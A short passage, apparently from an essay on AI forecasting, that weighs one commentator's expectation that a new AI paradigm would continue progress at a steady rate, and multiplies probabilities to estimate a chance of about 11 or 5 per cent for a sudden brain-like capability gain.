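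A new paradigm doesn't have to bring a jump in efficiency, though, and Alexander doesn't expect one. He thinks new methods have mostly let progress continue after an old one stopped turning extra compute into better results. If language models hit a limit, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, and then progress resuming from where it stopped at about the same rate. His forecast supports the part of the third premise about discovery and counts against the fourth premise. Multiplying his 53 per cent chance of a new paradigm by the sceptical 20 per cent chance of a sudden gain gives about 11 per cent, or about 5 per cent if only half of new paradigms would be brain-like.
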